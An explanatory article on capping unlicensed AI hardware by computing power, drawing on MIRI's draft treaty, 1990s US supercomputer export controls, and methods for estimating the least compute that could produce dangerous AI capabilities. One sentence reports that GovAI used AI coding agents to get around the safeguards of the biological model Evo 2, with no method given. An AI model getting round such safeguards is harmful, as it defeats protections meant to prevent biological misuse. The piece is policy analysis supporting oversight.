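# Licensing AI hardware by computing power: setting an unlicensed ceiling below what dangerous AI would need

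## What an unlicensed ceiling on AI hardware is

An unlicensed ceiling on AI hardware is a legal limit on how much AI computing power a person or organization may own, or link together, without getting permission or reporting it. Above the limit, the owner must register the machines, admit inspectors or obtain a license, depending on the proposal.

The most detailed version so far is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the ceiling at sixteen H100s, a type of data-center chip made by NVIDIA, or other hardware of equal power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A household with a gaming computer is far below the ceiling, while a company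 training a leading AI model exceeds it many hundreds of times over.

### The units

Two quantities with nearly identical names matter here. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total FLOP used to train an AI model measures the size of its training run. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. FLOP/s is then the car's speed. A slow car can cover any distance given enough time, so a limit on the speed of machines always depends on an unstated assumption about how long someone would be willing to run them.

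An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for such comparisons. A person doing one sum a second would need about 31 million years to match one second of its work. One H100 is still far too slow to train the largest AI models. A training run of 10^25 operations, or FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), would take it about 320 years at full speed, and real training never reaches full speed. Because the H100 is so common, regulators and researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents. "Sixteen H100-equivalents" means any collection of chips as fast as sixteen H100s.

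A consumer GPU is a graphics chip sold for gaming or personal computers, and it can also run or train AI models. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that ratio, sixteen H100s equal about 50 to 160 home computers, more than anyone would collect by accident.

AI hardware does three kinds of work. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Post-training is further training of an existing model to improve it or fit it to particular tasks, and it usually takes far fewer operations than the original training. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions out of it. A service with hundreds of millions of users can use more computation on inference in total than it used on training, but a single answer takes only a tiny fraction of the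 computation of a training run. A set of chips much too small to create a model may therefore be large enough to run one, which is a difficulty for a hardware ceiling.

### From eight chips to sixteen

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization that became MIRI. Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) recounts that its original aim was to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at essentially all mental tasks. Yudkowsky soon came to think that this would be a catastrophe and changed the institute's direction. It later took its present name, and Nate Soares is now its president.

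Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposed an early form of the ceiling, which limited use rather than possession. It called for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, supported by tracking every GPU sold. The cap would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) later proposed a limit on possession. It suggested setting the threshold at "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" and making it illegal to keep nine in a garage without international monitoring.

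Soon afterwards, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, raised the number to sixteen H100-equivalents. A footnote there explains that this is twice the book's clearly safe figure but "likely still safe for some time yet." Both that draft and the agreement of November 2025 describe their numbers as best guesses that would need more study, so neither eight nor sixteen is a measured threshold for danger.

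The November agreement is meant to stop progress toward superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which its drafters think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor any training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^24. The drafters chose the higher threshold because they expected no dangerous AI below it with the algorithms of mid-2025. Post-training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Every "covered chip cluster," a set of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

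The versions differ slightly in what they would limit, which matters to anyone who owns chips. The book's supplement would limit how many an individual may own. MIRI's announcement of the agreement describes a limit on how many may be in one unmonitored facility, and the limit in the agreement itself depends on whether chips are in the same place or networked together. Someone with ten H100s in one city and ten in another would exceed the supplement's limit but probably not the agreement's, so long as the two sets stay separate.

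### The condition the design rests on

Call the most AI computing power that ordinary people and businesses own *O*, the ceiling *C*, and the minimum dangerous compute *M*. That last term means the least computing power with which someone, using the best methods available at a given date, could produce a given dangerous capability. The ceiling does its job only if

*O* < *C* < *M*.

The three have to be in the same unit, so a regulator must first convert *M* from a number of operations into an amount of hardware running for a plausible length of time. Scher and colleagues write that the bound in their definition of a covered cluster should be high enough that regular people do not break the rules, and low enough to prevent dangerous AI activities and to make it hard to cheat by spreading one training run over many small sets of chips.

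*M* is undefined until someone specifies the dangerous capability. Superintelligence, the automation of AI research, a large-scale cyberattack and substantial help with a biological weapon could each have a different minimum, and a ceiling has to be below the lowest minimum among the capabilities it is meant to prevent. MIRI's draft is aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An allowance of sixteen H100s could be too small for superintelligence but still enough for help with a biological weapon or for a cyberattack.

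Deciding what counts as "ordinary" hardware takes some judgment. Scher and colleagues observe that individuals very rarely own more than sixteen H100s, which seems right, but MIRI also compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the ceiling and need no license, but three in one building exceed it. A single rack of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system also exceeds it, so the ceiling would require licenses for many machines that businesses buy for purposes unrelated to building superintelligence.

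*O* rises as chips become faster and cheaper, and *M* falls as better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations. If the two meet, no ceiling satisfies the condition, because any value of *C* high enough to spare ordinary owners would also allow enough computing power for dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues accept this. They expect that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving at the historical pace. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms, which is much more intrusive than a rule about chips. Without the research restrictions, the ceiling would need some other way to keep *M* from falling.

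### Too high or too low

A regulator who doesn't know *M* might set the ceiling too high, allowing someone to produce the dangerous capability on hardware that no one is watching. The regulator might also set it too low, so that laboratories, small firms and hobbyists need licenses for harmless work.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they grant that a limit of eight H100s would have some downside. But nine of the chips sell for at least $270,000, so they argue that a limit that is too low would hamper only a few people with interesting projects, whereas one that is too high "means everyone dies." They conclude that humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data center can safely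 be.

If superintelligence is as lethal as they believe, their argument for a lower ceiling is hard to fault, but it has no natural stopping point. By the same reasoning, a ceiling of four chips is better than eight, and one is better than four. In practice, each lower ceiling is harder to enforce because it covers more people and gives the authorities more places to search. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They call their own ceiling of sixteen chips "likely to be challenging" and chose it partly because anything lower looked even less feasible.

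Critics also dispute that the cost of strictness is small. Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organizations think such policies are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if implemented. Much of that economic damage seems to come from the halt in AI development rather than from the ceiling. Under the draft agreement, private owners could keep their large data centers and chips and continue running older models under inspection. A country could in principle require registration of large clusters without halting AI development. This would cost far less, but it would also provide far less protection, since registered owners could still train whatever they liked.

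### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

News reports and policy papers use "compute threshold" for at least three different things, and a number given for one does not apply to the others.

The most common compute threshold applies to a training run. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds that figure is presumed to be a model with "systemic risk," and the European Commission must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The duty to disclose a safety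 framework falls on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

These laws concern models and the companies that develop them. Someone could fill a warehouse in California with H100s and, as long as they never trained a large model, have nothing that met SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The 10^26 threshold also doesn't mark the point where danger starts. The legislature wrote in the bill, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for more legislation.

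A threshold on a single chip is different because it applies to the chip's design, regardless of how many chips a customer buys. American export rules use a score called Total Processing Performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its operations, to help determine which chips a seller may export without permission. An H100 scores about 15,840.

An unlicensed ceiling applies to the total hardware one party holds or links together, regardless of the type of chip or whether the chips have ever been used for training. The MIRI draft also limits training runs, with a prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. Its sixteen-chip ceiling exists to make that prohibition enforceable, because a banned training run on so little hardware would be impractically slow.

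### Why regulate hardware at all

Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone can test the model it already exists. A developer can, however, estimate in advance how many operations a planned training run will use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the advantages of regulating computing power. It adds that training requires computing power, and that the amount used is objective, quantifiable and verifiable by others afterwards.

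AI hardware is easier to control than algorithms and trained models, which are information that anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. They draw electricity, give off heat and take up space, and an inspector can count them before their owner trains anything. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A government that wants to track the chips can therefore start with these few companies.

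A count of chips still does not measure danger. The same law journal article says that a training threshold should be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not an end in itself. A hardware ceiling is a harsher filter, because an owner just under it may be entirely unknown to the authorities. A developer whose model falls just short of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, by contrast, is still a known company, and the Commission can designate the model on other grounds. Staying unknown is the whole benefit to the owner, but it also means that the authorities would get no warning if the ceiling were in the wrong place.

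### Who supports it

Most governments and AI companies have not endorsed anything like an unlicensed ceiling on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The American states that have legislated on the most powerful models, California, New York and Illinois, built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). MIRI suggests a first step well short of a ceiling, in which the United States and China each track AI chips domestically and share a limited amount of what they learn.

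## The precedent: American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States had a similar rule in the 1990s. A computer above a certain speed needed a license for export to countries such as China and Russia, while slower machines faced lighter controls or none. Officials wanted to set the limit above the speed of machines that were too common to control and below the speed that important military work required, which is in effect the condition *O* < *C* < *M*. The rule covered only exports and did not limit how many supercomputers an American company could own.

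### From named machines to a speed limit

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) give the early history in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that later became central to the policy. Through the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed explicit approval from the Commerce Department. Personal computers made that impractical, because factories around the world were making millions of them and dealers sold them to anyone. In January 1985 the department stopped requiring approval for the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. After that, the government needed a way to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers.

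In 1984 the United States made an arrangement to control supercomputer exports with Japan, whose manufacturers had become serious competitors. The two governments at first kept a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS score from its hardware alone, adjusting for the length of the numbers it worked on.

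Within two years, ordinary engineering workstations were over the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian workstation maker, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products now counted as supercomputers. The administration raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994 and began another review a year later. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study for that review and allowed about three months to complete it.

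### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman and colleagues reduced the case for controls to three "basic premises":

- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems, or can do so only in a severely degraded form.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

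If there are no such problems, or no adversary able to work on them, the controls have no purpose. If the machines cannot be controlled, the policy may be desirable but will not work.

To test the premises, they calculated two numbers. The lower bound was the speed of the faster of two machines: the most powerful computer that the authorities could not realistically keep from a foreign buyer, and the best one that the countries of concern already had. The upper bound was the lowest computing power needed by any important military application above that level. A valid threshold could be anywhere between the two. If uncontrollable machines could already run every application of concern, there would be no valid threshold.

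For mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On the other side, they found a group of weapons research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, starting at about 10,000, consisted of military operations such as detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. So a valid range existed in 1995, but it was narrow, and by their own forecast the lower bound would pass the first group of applications within about two years. (For scale, one H100 is about 140,000 times faster than a machine of 7,000 MTOPS, though it works on shorter numbers.)

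A regulator still had to choose a threshold within the range. One approach was to control everything that could be controlled by setting the threshold just above the lower bound. Another was to set it just below the least demanding application still worth protecting, which would free more sales from control without weakening security. Goodman and colleagues thought a threshold of 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS would soon be obsolete, while one of up to 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control of very few further applications. They saw little reason to go higher yet, and they wanted the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

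The lower bound for supercomputer controls differed slightly from *O*, the level of ordinary ownership, because it also accounted for machines that few people owned but no government could track. A ceiling on AI hardware could face the same problem. Even if hardly anyone owns more than sixteen H100s, a limit of sixteen is too low to enforce if inspectors cannot find a group of fifty.

### What made a machine uncontrollable

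Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree and judged each model on several features:

- **Units sold.** A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not of tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of the point where tracking became difficult ran from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- **Size.** A traditional supercomputer needed a special room, with its own cooling and power supply. A machine that fit in a rack or on a desk could be moved without anyone noticing.
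- **Price.** Many university and corporate departments could buy a system on their own authority if it cost less than about half a million dollars, so cheaper models had much larger markets.
- **Ease of upgrade.** In 1994 a Silicon Graphics server with two processors cost $128,000, and the full version with eighteen cost $1.2 million. Owners of this kind of machine could add processors themselves, so a buyer could import a small one legally and enlarge it later.
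- **Resale.** Dealers often bought in bulk and sold to customers the manufacturer never met. After two or three years there was also a large secondhand market.

By these tests, the most powerful uncontrollable machines of 1995 were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400. Both makers were confident they knew where nearly all the cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one now held. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, but acknowledged that some models might take only one year.

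### How little computing power a weapon needs

To find the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers for the least computing power their programs needed. Engineers nearly always find their current machine barely adequate, so this was an odd question for them, and their answers were rather subjective. The Defense Department had data on about 700 applications, but the data mostly recorded which computers people were using or hoped to get.

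Engineers could be using a computer far more powerful than they needed. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Senior computational scientists at the company estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A regulator who took the mainframe as the minimum would have overestimated the requirement by a factor of more than 200.

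The minimum computing power for a task also depended on how long the user could wait. A computer that takes a month to break a code is of no use to someone who must read the message within a day. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum also tended to fall as algorithms improved. Goodman and colleagues mentioned a common claim that scientists with poor hardware compensate by inventing better methods. If that was true of Russia or China, figures based on American practice were too high, but there was hardly any information to check this.

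Nuclear weapons and codebreaking had been two of the main reasons for the controls. Many people believed that designing a nuclear weapon took enormous computing power, but Goodman and colleagues said this had never been true. The designers of the first bombs used mechanical calculators, and a personal computer was more than enough for a basic design. More advanced weapons needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was already well below the lower bound, but they also needed nuclear test data, which was harder to get than computers. Codebreaking by trying every key was also a weak justification, because the work can be divided among any number of cheap machines.

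The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, came to a similar view in June 1998. Its study is summarized in *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. The study found personal computers adequate for the rudimentary weapons an emerging nuclear state was likely to build. Faster machines would help countries that already had test data, and China most of all if a treaty banned further tests. Controls on computers could therefore slow the improvement of existing arsenals but not stop a new country from making its first bomb.

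### The four tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a broad relaxation in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It divided the world into four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan: no license at any speed.
- **Tier 2**, much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe: a license above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel: a license above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for buyers who raised military or weapons proliferation concerns.
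- **Tier 4**, countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya: exports essentially prohibited.

The civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of the range that the Stanford study had found most workable. The military limit of 2,000 was far below the level the study considered uncontrollable, and GAO found that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen that limit.

Licenses granted for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that the new rule might not be the only cause. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 of the machines and India 19, all without individual licenses. Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was often hard to tell in China without government intelligence. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

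Congress partly reversed the change in late 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. The department also had to inspect every such machine after delivery. An inspection could confirm that the computer was where it should be, but officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. China allowed no inspections before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. In January 2002 more than 700 checks were still outstanding, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

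### The evidence for "uncontrollable"

GAO's 1998 audit found no empirical evidence or analysis in the Stanford study to support its conclusion that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had argued that the cost of controlling them was no longer tolerable, but they had not calculated that cost. Their criteria were also vague, since a figure somewhere between 200 and several thousand units is of little use to an official.

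GAO then checked whether countries in tier 3 could get comparable machines elsewhere. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan and Germany had their own export controls. The auditors concluded that those countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept.

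They were partly arguing about different things, since GAO asked whether a foreign company would sell the machine, while Goodman and colleagues were more concerned with whether anyone could keep track of American machines once dealers had sold thousands of them. GAO also asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, and they had none to offer. This is some evidence against such upgrades, but the same agencies had little ability to see inside a computer in China. Harold Johnson of GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the auditors had not tried to determine the right threshold (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The audit did not refute the lower bound, though it left it unproven.

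GAO's other objection seems more serious. The government had asked the Stanford team to assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, but the team described only American uses. Its principal author said the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department did not assess the threat either, and a former official said this was because nobody had given it that task. The administration therefore raised the limits without knowing which countries could use the extra computing power, or for what.

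A follow-up study for the government, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the controls still viable, though much weaker than before. There were plenty of military applications, but it had become difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that would be seriously hindered by a lack of controllable hardware.

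### Linked machines

In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues had recognized that buyers could get around any limit on single computers by connecting many small machines into a cluster. If none of the parts could be controlled, neither could the cluster. They nevertheless decided that clusters should not set the lower bound, because the networks joining the machines were too slow for many tasks. In one test, a weather model ran four times slower on a cluster of up to sixteen IBM workstations than on a single-processor Cray, and adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. But they warned that the controls could collapse if the industry turned to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine into powerful systems.

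GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine going to a tier 3 country was 28,000. One of the clusters it pictured was at a research center in India. GAO called the export control system ineffective because it could not prevent countries of concern from linking uncontrolled computers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the weapons laboratories, warned in a study that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security."

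A cluster was still not as good as a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. In 2002 GAO argued against raising the limit because this would let countries buy machines they had found difficult to build. The controls were probably still a nuisance to a foreign weapons program in 2000, but they were no longer a barrier to work that divided well among many computers.

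The measure was also failing, because MTOPS took little account of how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Two machines with the same real performance could therefore receive different legal treatment. In 2004, according to GAO's follow-up to its 2000 report, a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a simpler measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. It later replaced MTOPS in the export rules, which changed how officials scored a machine but did nothing to stop anyone from linking several.

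### A threshold that followed the market

The main steps in the limit for countries such as China and Russia were these:

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1994 to 2002 the limit doubled about every fourteen months. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, close to the lower bound for an entire machine five years earlier. That month the government based the new limit on an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, which manufacturers expected to be widely available in early 2001, and set it slightly higher, at 28,000. The law required the President to address every potential military use up to the new limit, but his report covered 22 of the 172 known uses that GAO counted.

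The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on a forecast that ten named companies would soon be selling machines of about that speed. When GAO contacted them in 2002, only one was doing so. The old limit was not costing exporters much business either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only sixteen license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new level on the market and on what it believed it could control, not on military applications. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, so by then the limit protected almost nothing that the 1995 method would have used as an upper bound. The State Department defended the decision by arguing that clusters had made effective control impossible. The United States also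 acted alone, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

### What carries over to AI

The two-bound method applies to AI hardware almost unchanged, and so does the difficulty of keeping it up to date. Officials could find the lower bound in sales catalogs and manufacturers' forecasts. The upper bound required interviews, intelligence about foreign programs and a judgment about which dangers mattered, so the government kept updating the lower bound and neglected the upper one. An AI regulator could easily do the same, since counting chips is much simpler than estimating the least computing power that dangerous AI would need. If the regulator then raised the ceiling whenever ordinary hardware improved, the ceiling could pass the danger level without anyone deciding to allow it.

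Clusters were an awkward exception in 1995, but they are the normal case in AI because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. A limit on single machines would therefore be nearly useless, and MIRI's draft sensibly counts all the chips in one place or on one network. But a total is harder to enforce than a limit on each sale. Officials can enforce a sales limit by stopping shipments at the border, while enforcing a total requires them to know where the chips go afterwards and what their owners connect them to. Tracking machines after sale was the least effective part of the 1990s system.

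The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of computers was in the 1990s. Supercomputers then increasingly used the same processors as workstations, and dozens of companies sold personal computers. The most capable AI chips come from only a few companies, and the United States already restricts their export. AI chips far outnumber the machines that computer makers struggled to track in 1995, but the largest data centers are easy to find. Small groups of chips near the ceiling are harder to find, and they resemble the Silicon Graphics servers much more than a Cray.

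The export controls were worth having even if they only made a foreign weapons program slower and more expensive. Goodman and colleagues thought it "all but inevitable" that an adversary would someday use an American computer to harm Americans. Delay might also justify a ceiling meant to hinder cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither delay nor a ceiling that most people obey would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

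The minimum is also harder to find for AI. The military applications of the 1990s already existed, so researchers could ask the people who ran them how much computing power the applications needed. Even then, the estimated minimum for the F-117A was less than 1/200 of the computing power its designers had used. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a regulator has no working example to start from.

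## Estimating the least compute that could produce a dangerous capability

Almost all evidence about the minimum dangerous compute, *M*, sets an upper limit on it. If a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and testers find that it can break into a bank's network unaided, then *M* for that kind of attack is at most 10^25 FLOP. If the testers find nothing dangerous, *M* could still be 10^25 FLOP or less. The testers may have missed the ability, or another team might produce it with a different training method or different data, using the same amount of compute or a hundredth as much.

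A dangerous model therefore puts an upper bound on *M*, but a regulator needs a lower bound to set a ceiling beneath *M*, and no observation provides one. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, illustrates the problem with a brick bridge. Someone who knows of only one bridge, made of 100,000 bricks, can tell that 100,000 are enough to build a bridge but not how few would do.

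If many well-funded companies train models at 10^25 FLOP for years and none is dangerous, it becomes less likely that their methods could produce a dangerous model at 10^22 FLOP. But this is evidence only about the methods those companies tried, and it weakens as methods improve.

### Different dangers, different minimums

For some dangers, an upper bound on the compute needed already exists, or nearly does. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that general-purpose models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus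 from scratch than non-experts with only the internet. A feasible protocol is still some way from a weapon, so a regulator would have to decide how much help counts as dangerous before estimating how much computing power produces it.

Specialized biological models may need much less compute to become dangerous. Developers train them on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so no compute goes to learning to write essays or code. President Biden's executive order on AI, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, took account of this by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for general models.

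The training compute of the largest biological AI models rises two- to fourfold a year, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organization GovAI. GovAI also used AI coding agents to get around the safeguards of one such model, Evo 2. Even then, it judged the risk of misuse to be probably low, partly because better biological models were already public. So nobody has shown that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could cause a catastrophe, but there is reason to think that a limit chosen with chatbots in mind would be too high for a model that designs proteins.

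Scher and colleagues point out that an AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would compensate for restrictions on hardware. Such a model would lower the minimum compute needed for every other dangerous capability, so a regulator might want to prevent it even if it could not harm anyone directly.

For superintelligence, every estimate of the minimum extrapolates from weaker systems or from the human brain.

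### Starting from existing models

The simplest method is to list existing models with their training compute and capabilities, then choose a limit by comparison. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* does this for the draft treaty. It estimates that training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025, and MIRI did not think even the frontier models of the time posed the kind of danger it was concerned about. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little below both training figures.

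The method needs each model's training compute and some measure of its ability, and neither is easy to get. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to use training compute for forecasting but found that developers no longer publish it for most frontier models. The models most likely to set a new upper bound on *M* are therefore the ones missing this figure. A government could require companies to disclose it, but an outside researcher can only estimate it.

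A model's measured ability depends on how hard the testers try. Pimpale and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With a simple setup that let the model run commands and edit files, it solved about 33 percent. The best public setup using the same model solved 62.2 percent. The higher score came from better tools and instructions, and sometimes more attempts, with no extra training compute.

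AISI has the same difficulty with its tests of hacking ability. It normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per task. This makes results comparable from year to year, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. In longer exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. A finding that 10^25 FLOP is too little to produce a dangerous model can therefore become false without any new training, if someone finds a better way to use an existing model or runs it for longer.

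### From prediction error to real tasks

A forecaster can also extrapolate from small models to large ones. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers call their average error the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the loss of many models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the formula gives the lowest loss that can be reached with a given amount of computation.

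But a loss has no obvious meaning outside training, and nobody knows which loss corresponds to the ability to design a pathogen. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to connect loss to ability, based on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence." Under this assumption, if an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of real scientists, the model must be at least as good at writing them as the scientists are.

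Barnett and Besiroglu start from the gap between a model's loss and *E*, which measures how much the model's writing differs, statistically, from human writing. A perfect judge would gather evidence at a rate set by that gap, so halving the gap doubles the number of tokens the judge must read before being, say, 90 percent sure that the author is a machine. Human judges need more text, by a multiple called the slowdown factor. The forecaster then chooses a length of text over which it would be impressive for a model to go undetected. In chess, they suggest, a model that a grandmaster could identify only after 250 moves would probably play about as well as a grandmaster, since most games end sooner. For science, the natural length is that of a paper. Finally, the scaling law gives the computation needed to shrink the gap enough for the model to go undetected over the chosen length.

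Epoch AI, the research group where both of them worked, later published its default inputs, which put the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens and the slowdown factor at about 53. With Epoch's constants, these figures give roughly 10^31 FLOP. But Epoch's range for the required length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and 21,000 tokens, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, gives roughly 10^35 FLOP.

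The estimate varies so much because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Doubling the length over which the model must pass as human multiplies the required computation by about 90. The slowdown factor adds even more uncertainty. Epoch's guesses for it, informed by a poll of its staff, ranged from about 10 to 290, and that range alone changes the result more than a billionfold. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this range, in which volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent confident about who wrote it.

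Even with perfect inputs, the method would give only an upper bound, because an AI might do excellent science without being able to imitate a scientist, just as a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Epoch thought the true requirement was probably within a few orders of magnitude of the bound, so long as models of this kind remained the main approach to AI. It therefore moved its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by five sevenths. An estimate of 10^32, for example, became 10^30. The direction of this correction makes sense, but its size looks like a guess.

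Epoch's target also differs from the one a regulator would choose. Epoch estimated the computation needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that gives useful help with a biological weapon could need far less computation, and superintelligence could need more.

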